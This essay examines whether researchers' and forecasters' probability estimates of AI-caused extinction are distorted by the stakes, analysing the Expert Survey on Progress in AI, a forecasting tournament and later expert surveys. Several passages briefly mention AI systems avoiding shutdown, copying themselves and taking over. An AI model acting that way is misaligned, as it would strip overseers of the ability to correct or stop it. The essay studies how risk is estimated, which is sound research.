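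Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the payments that motivate an expert to advise honestly amount to giving or selling her shares in the decision-maker's project. She must never hold a position that profits from its failure. In a sense, everyone already holds shares in human survival. This gives AI experts a reason to recommend what they think is best, though they may weigh the drawbacks differently from the decision-maker. It gives them no similar reason to state an accurate probability, so an expert may misstate the probability even when she sincerely believes her advice.

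Giving the two tasks to different people can avoid the problem. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert sometimes knows the best action, and when they do, the decision-maker always follows their advice. The second expert can't affect the choice in those cases, so the decision-maker can safely pay them for accuracy alone. Paired questions instead give both tasks to the same person.

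### Why these payments fail for AI catastrophe

An expert can't collect a payment after human extinction, so a dollar in that event is worth nothing to her. The farmer's formula therefore multiplies her odds of extinction by zero. If she cares only about the money, her best report is 0%, whatever she believes, because she collects only if humanity survives, and in that case 0% earns the highest score.

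Betting markets have a similar problem because, as *futarchy xrisks and near misses* points out, a person who bets on a catastrophe makes money only if it happens. The post also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to trade tickets to refuges, and notes that many catastrophes would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone. Payments are therefore more feasible for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity than for extinction, but an expert might still have to wait decades to be paid.

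Most surveys pay nothing for accuracy, so in the trigger example exaggerating would cost the expert nothing instead of 90 cents. Unpaid answers aren't necessarily worse. Armantier and Treich found that unpaid subjects gave less biased, though noisier, probabilities than paid ones, but those subjects were estimating dice rolls and had no decision to influence. A 2022 forecasting tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers and so doesn't penalise an exaggeration that everyone shares.

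Unchecked forecasts are also a severe problem here. Suppose one expert says the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 30%, and another says it is 0.3%. If the government pauses and no catastrophe follows, nobody learns whose estimate was closer. An expert who wins a precaution by exaggerating the risk also prevents her forecast from being tested.

### Whether anonymity and small influence keep people honest

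A survey respondent has much less influence than the single expert in the trigger example. Suppose the precaution is worth $10,000 to her, but her answer has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of deciding whether it is taken. Exaggerating then gains her 50 cents on average, less than the 90 cents it costs her under the quadratic score. If the survey pays nothing, a mild dislike of giving a false answer might be enough to keep her honest. Similarly, Boutilier notes that officials can reduce the motive to misreport, but not remove it, by keeping their trigger secret.

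How the researchers summarise the answers matters too. If one of 100 respondents says 50% instead of 2%, the average rises by almost half a percentage point, while the median, the middle answer, barely changes.

Anonymity removes some career pressures and the embarrassment of defending an extreme number in public. But the researchers still publish the combined result, so a respondent who wants to influence policy keeps a motive to slant their answer.

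Experts who care about everyone a catastrophe would kill may be willing to answer falsely even if their answer has little influence. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of securing a precaution that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that answer would save 80 lives on average. Someone who reasons this way could think a false answer on an anonymous form is well justified, though most respondents probably never make the calculation.

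## Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known paired questions about AI risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate the probability of human extinction, and many also say how much priority safety research deserves or how fast AI should advance. Each respondent has little to gain from misreporting, because the answers are anonymous and there are many respondents.

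### Who took part

For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of about 21,800 people, and 2,778 of them replied (15%). The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues and drew 738 replies (17%). Almost all the questions were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so changes in opinion can be tracked over time (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025.

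Grace and colleagues offered respondents $50 each for taking part, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. The payment didn't depend on their answers.

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, they would raise both the average probability and the share who want caution, even if everyone answered honestly. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that this effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group.

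That 5% is also evidence against deliberate exaggeration, because people who have hardly thought about AI catastrophe have little reason to try to influence policy through an anonymous survey. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. Some of them may have exaggerated, but they may also have learned something, or started reading because they were already worried. People in both groups could still have unintentionally given higher probabilities because the outcome would be so bad.

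### What they said about extinction

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction, a design called a **split-ballot experiment**. In the plainest version, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of "future AI advances". The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the plainest wording.

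Everyone also received a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Human extinction was the example of an extremely bad effect.

| Outcome (2023 survey) | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
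| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect of human-level machines | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the respondents who were asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities, and the same thing happened in 2022. Moving from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 2.1, the same factor by which the doctor in the earlier example deliberately changed hers. Anyone looking for an effect of the stakes in these data would have to separate it from accidental wording effects that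 are just as large.

The broader question produced a similarly odd result. Respondents had to assume that human-level machines would exist, which should if anything have made a terrible outcome look more likely. But the mean probability they gave it was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the extinction questions, which nearly all the same people answered. The medians differ much less, so the gap must come mostly from people who gave high estimates. They may have given lower numbers on the broader question because they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

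People unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller, since the public's estimates can change enormously with the answer format. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. That seems right, but it rules out only one kind of error. Other surveys have found lower figures. Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey asked 524 machine-learning researchers about a similar list of five outcomes and found a median of 2% for extremely bad ones.

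### What they said about caution

About half of the 2023 respondents (1,329 people) answered a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Grace and colleagues defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems instead of improving their capabilities. Given five options from "much less" to "much more", 70% chose "more" or "much more".

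In another question, respondents chose the "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" that would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Pace that would make them most optimistic | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the objection that slowing down would let a rival take the lead.

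The question still isn't quite a request for a recommendation. One respondent might feel most optimistic about slower AI progress but think no government could bring it about. Another might want faster progress because of the diseases AI could cure, even at a substantial risk of catastrophe.

### What two separate majorities can show

On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. When asked about safety research, 70% wanted more. These totals don't establish that the researchers who see a substantial risk are the ones who want more safety research, because very different combinations of individual answers could produce them.

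The totals don't show whether worried researchers are more likely than others to want more safety research. Overall, 70% of respondents wanted more, and 58% gave a probability of at least 5%. If everyone in that 58% wanted more safety research, the remaining 12% of respondents who wanted it came from the 42% who gave a lower probability. Support would then be 100% among the worried and 29% among the rest. If instead everyone in the 42% wanted more, the remaining 28% came from the worried group, and support would be 100% among the less worried and 48% among the worried.

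The percentages do set minimums for how many researchers held some combinations of views. At least 12% must have given a probability below 5% and still wanted more safety research. Since 70% wanted more safety research and only 35% preferred slower progress, at least 35% must have wanted more safety research without preferring slower progress. At least 23% must have given a probability of 5% or more without preferring slower progress. These minimums are subject to sampling error, but they hold even where different people answered the questions, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random.

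Answers to another question suggest that many respondents did not want to alarm anyone. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far other people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and about 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". By the same arithmetic, at least 12% of researchers both held this view and gave a 5% or higher chance of an extremely bad outcome. These researchers seem unlikely to have raised their estimates to spread concern.

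### The table that could be made

Random assignment of questions in the 2023 survey only partly limits which answers can be paired. Every respondent who finished the survey received the broader question and one of the three extinction questions. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that assignment in one part of the survey was unrelated to assignment in another. So nearly all of the 1,329 people who gave a view on safety research should also have given two probabilities. About 660 of them should have seen the plain extinction wording, and about 330 should have seen each of the other two wordings.

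In the main results of both versions of the paper, Grace and colleagues compare the probabilities by region, by sector and by how much thought people had given the subject, but not by respondents' answers about safety research or speed. The anonymised data are public, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing them, so a table comparing the probabilities with those answers would take little work to produce.

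A table comparing each respondent's risk probability with their view on safety research would still not show whether the probabilities were driven by the size of the possible loss, because Grace and colleagues did not also ask how likely a bad outcome would have to be to justify action. The table would be most useful for finding respondents whose two answers don't match. About one respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If many of them wanted no extra safety research, they probably hadn't inflated their figures to win support for it.

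In one survey question, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% did so for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers can't show whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

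### Why "more than now" says little

The 70% figure may not show strong support for caution, because a person's answer depends on how much safety research they think already exists, and few AI researchers have any reason to know the true amount. Suppose Ana believes the world spends $50 million a year on it and should spend $500 million, while Ben believes the world already spends $5 billion and that $4 billion would be enough. Ana answers "much more" and Ben answers "less", yet Ben wants to spend eight times as much as Ana.

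The answer also doesn't include an amount, so someone who would raise spending by a tenth and someone who would raise it a hundredfold both count towards the 70%.

A small increase in research spending can be worthwhile at almost any probability of catastrophe. Suppose an extra $10 million of research would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. The action threshold, C/(eL), is then 0.1%, and the increase is worth its cost at any probability above that. A researcher who thinks the probability is 0.2% and one who thinks it is 60% should both say "more". We can therefore infer almost nothing from that answer about what probability either believes, and we can't infer whether either reported a higher probability than they believed.

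The question about safety research also covers more than extinction risk. Its examples included making machine-learning systems easier for humans to interpret, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models, which made no noticeable difference to their answers. A person who is certain that AI will never threaten humanity's survival might want more of all of these, and so might answer 0% for extinction and "much more" for safety research because the two answers are about different problems.

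Respondents sound less enthusiastic about safety work when they have to compare it with something else. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Russell's problem is narrower than safety research as a whole, so this result doesn't contradict their support for more safety research. Still, that support is easy to give when respondents don't have to say what should get less attention in exchange.

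### More caution, the same median

The share of researchers who wanted safety prioritized more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Over the same period, the median probability researchers gave for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

This is mild evidence against loss-driven reporting. If researchers had come to dread a catastrophe more, and that dread had affected their forecasts, their reported probabilities should have risen along with their support for precautions. But the median could have stayed flat even if dread does affect forecasts. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest rise might leave the middle respondent at 5%. Researchers' credences might have fallen while their dread increased. They may also have wanted more safety research for reasons unrelated to dread, such as a belief that it had become more likely to work. Only 167 people answered the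 question about priority in 2016, though the 19-point rise is too large to be due to chance alone.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes on the broader question fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The mean on the plain extinction question barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. Support for safety research rose slightly over the same period. The comparison between years is less reliable than the one within 2023, because only 73% of those who began the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023.

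Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts had still not published the results by the end of October 2025.

### Whether the questions take the risk for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American that the survey's questions presuppose existential risk from AI. If he is right, researchers who reject that premise may have had to answer questions that assume it, and the published probabilities may be too high for reasons unrelated to how respondents weigh potential losses.

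The wording supports part of this objection. The broader question requires respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which many researchers doubt. It also gives extinction as the standard example of a very bad result. The three extinction questions assume less, and a respondent who thinks the idea absurd can enter 0%. But even a question that doesn't assert a danger can make it seem worth taking seriously. Someone who had never considered extinction might reason that the researchers wouldn't ask about it if the risk were zero.

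AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint that unconcerned researchers quit the survey because they were annoyed by so many questions about extinction. This complaint is related to Dietterich's, though the *FAQ* does not mention him. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example, and the direct extinction question came at the end. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if the least concerned 5% had left early, and the least concerned 5% of those remaining had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to it would still be 5%.

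That is a convincing answer about people leaving, but it doesn't show that those who stayed were unaffected by the wording. Anyone with the data could partly test this by checking whether the half who began with everyday risks gave lower probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. A difference would show that the context matters, but not whether respondents had reacted to the stakes or had been reminded of more ways for things to go wrong.

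Some critics object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves little room for other kinds of concerns. The *FAQ* grants that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that policy already depends on guesses about the future and that it is better to make them openly. It adds that even rough answers are enough to refute the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

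### Surveys that ask for no probability

In 2025, researchers at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 50% more than in the 2023 ESPAI. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

This result and a median of 5% for extinction can both be right, though they look hard to reconcile. A researcher might put extinction at 5% and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In ESPAI, too, false information was the scenario that the largest number of respondents thought deserved serious concern. Asking for someone's chief worry can't distinguish a person who ranks extinction second from one who thinks it impossible.

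The 3% could still be evidence for or against loss-driven reporting. Anyone who multiplied a 5% probability by the harm of human extinction would probably rank extinction above every other danger. If most researchers don't, their credences may be far below 5%, in which case something has raised the probabilities reported in ESPAI. Or they may not weigh dangers by multiplying at all, in which case the stakes of extinction influence their thinking less than loss-driven reporting would require. Asking the same people for both their chief worry and their probability of extinction would help to decide between these explanations.

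The two samples may also differ. AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a 4% response rate, that its organisers used unclear criteria to choose whom to include, and that they apparently excluded about 20% of completed responses. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but a 4% response rate leaves more room for selection than a 15% one.

Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing the London survey, reported that four in ten respondents thought AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. Someone content with the current pace can reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down. In ESPAI, 27% preferred the current speed and 35% preferred something slower, and both groups could have rejected "as quickly as possible".

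In a smaller 2025 survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey's author emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

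Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" commits a person to very little, since many people would agree even if they thought catastrophe only 1% likely. The results on familiarity are more useful, because knowing the arguments could affect both a researcher's probability estimate and the caution they recommend. If learning the arguments raises both, the two answers will be correlated without any misreporting. But people who are already worried may also seek out the arguments, as Grace and colleagues note about the respondents who had thought most about the subject. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the worry or the familiarity came first.

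Answers to a question that seems to be only about likelihood can also depend on each respondent's threshold for a word such as "plausible". In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One person may call a 1% chance plausible while another reserves the word for 20%, and someone who dreads nuclear war may use it more readily. The 36% figure therefore reflects both respondents' beliefs about the risk and their thresholds for calling it plausible, and the answers can't be used to separate the two.

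### The November 2026 survey

In November 2026, Sandle reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This seems to be a large change from 2023, when only 35% of ESPAI's respondents preferred slower progress. Sandle took the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

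Opinion may well have shifted that far, because AI advanced a great deal in those three years. A researcher who was happy with the speed of progress in 2023 could want slower progress in 2026 only because they believed AI was now moving faster. "Slower" has the same weakness as "more" in the question about safety research, because the pace respondents compare it with has changed.

The questions were probably not equivalent either. ESPAI's question was about progress in general and offered no option of stopping, while the newer result is about the most advanced systems. A researcher might want to halt the training of the largest models and speed up everything else. Sandle's summary does not give the exact wording or the number of people surveyed. Without those and a response rate, it is hard to say how much of the difference between 35% and more than half reflects a real change of view.

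The summary also combines slowing with stopping, although a complete halt would give up far more and would usually have a much higher action threshold. It doesn't report a probability of catastrophe either. If the organisers asked respondents for one, they could at least count those who favour a halt at 1% and those who oppose one at 30%.

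## Forecasting tournaments and expert meetings that also asked where resources should go

The AI researchers in Grace's surveys could ask for more safety research without saying what should get less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked 169 people to divide fixed sums of money and a fixed number of researchers between AI and other threats to humanity. They also estimated how likely each threat was, in a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

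### How the tournament worked

About half of the participants were **superforecasters**, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. The rest were experts, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. The contest had four stages, covered 59 questions and closed on 31 October 2022.

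The organisers offered prizes for well-argued explanations and rewards for accuracy. For dates after 2030, which were too distant to check, they used **reciprocal scoring**. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best scored highest.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists these incentives among the differences between the tournament and ordinary surveys. But for the long-range questions, the incentive for honesty was indirect at best. If a participant believes the risk of extinction from AI is 1% and expects the median expert to say 3%, her reciprocal score is the same whether she gives her own forecast as 1% or 20%, as long as she predicts 3% for the experts. The prizes may have discouraged wild exaggeration, since she would have had to defend the 20%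 in writing.

The predictions about other people's forecasts are useful evidence because participants lost points for inaccuracy. Those most worried about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Someone knowingly exaggerating the risk had nothing to gain from that mistake. It looks more like the result of sincere belief, held by people who assumed others shared it, although dread could still have raised their estimates of the risk.

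The same worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The organisers suspected that people search harder for evidence for their own side when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They might do this because the stakes influence their forecasts, but loyalty to a favourite argument would explain it equally well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025, which covered subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Good forecasts on these questions are weak evidence that forecasts about extinction are undistorted, because few people would distort a forecast about renewable energy to help prevent extinction.

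### What the forecasters expected

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Forecasters and danger | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, on AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, on nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
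| AI experts, on AI | 12% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument barely narrowed such gaps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

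The superforecasters' figure was low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Their median was 1%, while the same people's median for extinction from AI without that assumption had been 0.225%. Among the AI experts who answered, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

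People who scored well on predicting others' forecasts also gave lower risks. The median for extinction from AI was 3% among AI experts, but 0.24% among the fifth of them with the highest reciprocal scores. This is weak evidence that better forecasters were less alarmed or less inclined to exaggerate, because that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, which may only mean that they are a small community whose members have talked a lot. Anyone who happens to share the most common view will also find other people easier to predict.

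### Dividing money and researchers

Participants answered three questions about resources, once when they joined and again after the tournament:

- Given an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, how would you divide it among a list of topics?
- Given the time of 100 new researchers, all generalists who could be effective in many fields, how would you divide them among the topics?
- Suppose that no government, public institution, private organisation or individual yet spends anything on avoiding catastrophes. What fraction of $50 billion would you give to each area?

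The questions about the $10,000 and the researchers concern **marginal allocation**, meaning where the next dollar or person should go, given existing efforts. The $50 billion question concerns **total allocation**, because the respondent divides the whole budget from scratch.

In both surveys, both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters in the second survey gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Both groups also gave AI a smaller share on the $50 billion question than on the other two, in both surveys.

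People who put extinction from AI at well under 1%, and thought nuclear catastrophe was more likely than AI catastrophe, still wanted the next dollar to go to reducing AI risk. These views are consistent, because a low probability can justify a lot of spending when the harm is large enough. But it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons they had.

### Why AI came first

Hadshar suggests that forecasters saw AI as underfunded. Suppose each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same percentage of the original risk. The best way to divide a whole budget is then in proportion to the probabilities. Using the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, a budget split between nuclear risk and AI risk would give about 65% to nuclear and 35% to AI. But if the world already spent ten times as much on nuclear risk as on AI risk, the next dollar would do more than five times as much good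 if it went to AI rather than nuclear.

If that is how participants reasoned, AI's share should have fallen when they had to imagine a world with no existing spending, and it did. But the amount changed along with the starting point, so the starting point may not fully explain the drop. A participant in 2022 might have thought AI safety could easily absorb $10,000 but not a large part of $50 billion. Underfunding also can't fully explain why participants favored AI, since AI still came first in three of the four divisions of the $50 billion.

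Participants may also have cared more about extinction than about catastrophes with survivors. On the superforecasters' medians, the chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction is about 3.9% for nuclear weapons and 1.75% for AI, a gap of about 2.2 percentage points. The chance of extinction is about 0.3 points higher for AI. AI is therefore the larger danger overall for anyone who thinks extinction is more than about seven times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors, though subtracting medians is only roughly right. Many people would think so even without an unusual dread of extinction, because it kills ten times as many people as the smallest event the tournament counted as a catastrophe and also ends all future generations.

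Tractability, or how far money can reduce a danger, is harder to assess. Some participants may have thought that nuclear risk depends on a few governments no charity can influence, while a few good researchers could make a real difference to AI. None of the three questions covered how much a dollar would achieve, so the answers don't show whether they did. But unless returns diminish as spending grows, tractability and the weight a person gives to extinction should be the same whether that person is dividing $10,000 or $50 billion, so neither can explain by itself why AI's share fell.

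Participants spent months in teams, but conformity within those teams can't have put AI first, because participants already ranked it first when they joined, before they had met their teammates. The only ranking in which AI lost first place came afterwards. Wider influences might explain its initial position. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of its main causes. Anyone joining a contest about existential risk could probably also guess which topics the organisers took seriously. The change between the two surveys is uncertain, because only some of the participants answered the later one.

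Superforecasters may have kept their caution out of the probabilities and put it into the allocation, and this is the explanation that matters most for paired questions. Someone trained to give accurate forecasts might report 0.38% because they believe it, then give AI the most money because extinction would be so terrible, as an honest expert with a strong aversion to catastrophe would. But a superforecaster who privately believed 2% and reported 0.38% to avoid looking gullible to colleagues would probably have divided the money the same way.

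The superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about half that of a nuclear one, so they probably weren't choosing numbers to justify ranking AI first. They also can't have been ranking dangers by the probability of catastrophe alone, because nuclear weapons would then have come first each time.

### Why shares of a budget hide the loss ratio

A person who divides a fixed budget reveals how they compare the dangers with each other, but not how much caution they want overall. Suppose Priya thinks a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a false alarm, and Lev thinks a hundred times. If they agree on the probabilities, on what money can achieve and on how the dangers compare, they will divide the $10,000 identically. Priya's greater dread multiplies the value of every topic by the same amount, so it doesn't change how she divides the money. But her far higher loss ratio gives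 her a much stronger motive to raise the probabilities she reports.

The tournament's allocation questions could reveal someone who exaggerates one danger relative to the others, but not someone who exaggerates all of them. The institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters. Applying a high loss ratio to every catastrophe would produce that pattern, as would a gloomy view of the world or a habit of writing 5% where someone else writes 0.5%.

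### How the answer format changed the public's estimates

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. The public's median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample to give their estimates as a "1-in-X chance" and showed them ten events for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

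The fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million is a factor of about 790,000 in odds. The loss ratio can't explain it, because the stakes were the same both times and changing the answer format didn't make people care less about extinction. The change is also much larger than the effect of stakes, since it is 13.6 in log-odds, while the full loss ratio of an expert who would act at 5% moves a report by only 2.9.

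The organisers introduced the 1-in-X format and the list of rare events together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall. Reading about lightning strikes or the chance of a newborn becoming president may have pulled people towards very small probabilities. A commenter on the results suggested trying the same rare events written as percentages, and the 1-in-X format with more common events such as the roll of a die, which would separate the two causes.

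It matters more whether experts would show the same effect. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected tournament participants to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the public's odds moved by a factor of 790,000, so a much smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' odds moved by a factor of 790, their 3% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 26,000.

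The background material for the AI questions may have anchored the experts too. By one reader's count, it listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%. They may have reached it independently, but nobody asked a similar group of experts who had not seen the list.

Anyone comparing probabilities with recommendations therefore has to give every respondent the same format. If one survey asks for percentages and another for odds, we can't infer anything about stakes from a difference between their results. Even within one survey, people who think in percentages may give higher risk estimates than people who think in odds, which would add noise to the slope test.

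### Safety leaders with high estimates

In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of existential risk work, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

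The survey also asked whether the community working on existential risk should, at the current margin, direct more or fewer resources to several kinds of danger. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. For people using AI to seize power, such as a permanent authoritarian state, the average was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more.

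These answers are weaker evidence against exaggeration than they first appear. Somebody who had inflated their probability to win money for the problem of misaligned AI would be unlikely to recommend spending less on it, but the probability question covered a broader event than the resources question. It didn't mention AI, and it included disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment.

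The resources question was also about what this community should do, and the community already does a lot of work on misaligned AI. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. A reader of the results guessed that some people had voted for more resources for every danger, while others had assumed a fixed total, so that more for one danger meant less for another. People in those two groups could give different answers even if they held the same views.

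The form had no category for some of the caution respondents favoured. One wrote that slowing or pausing AI should be a category of its own and deserved "much more". When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, attendees favoured advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. A person can want to stop AI development altogether and still think additional money should go to something other than technical research.

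The lean towards fewer resources for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected highly capable AI to arrive later. Those who gave even odds of it by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it after 2032 leaned clearly towards fewer. People who expected it sooner also tended to give higher risk probabilities, though the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25). Honest respondents who think dangerous AI is close would give higher probabilities and favour more resources.

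Attendees are also an unusual group, because most had already decided to devote their careers to these dangers. One critic argued that the summit's reading list had promoted concern about people using AI to seize power, and that the survey then presented the same concern as a consensus. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had largely determined which papers got attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. If the critic is even partly right, conformity explains some of the +0.78.

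Comparing the survey with the tournament shows that views on where additional money should go follow risk probabilities only loosely. The safety leaders' median estimate was 25% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a difference of almost 90 times in odds, although the two groups were estimating different events. Yet the superforecasters put AI first for additional money, while the safety leaders leaned slightly against the AI danger that people most often associate with extinction. Both groups based their answers partly on how much money each area already had.

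### Why worried and sceptical forecasters stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an **adversarial collaboration**, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI worked together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that they chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They found the experts mainly through recommendations from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

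Participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and summarising each other's views on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

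Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also didn't disagree much about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

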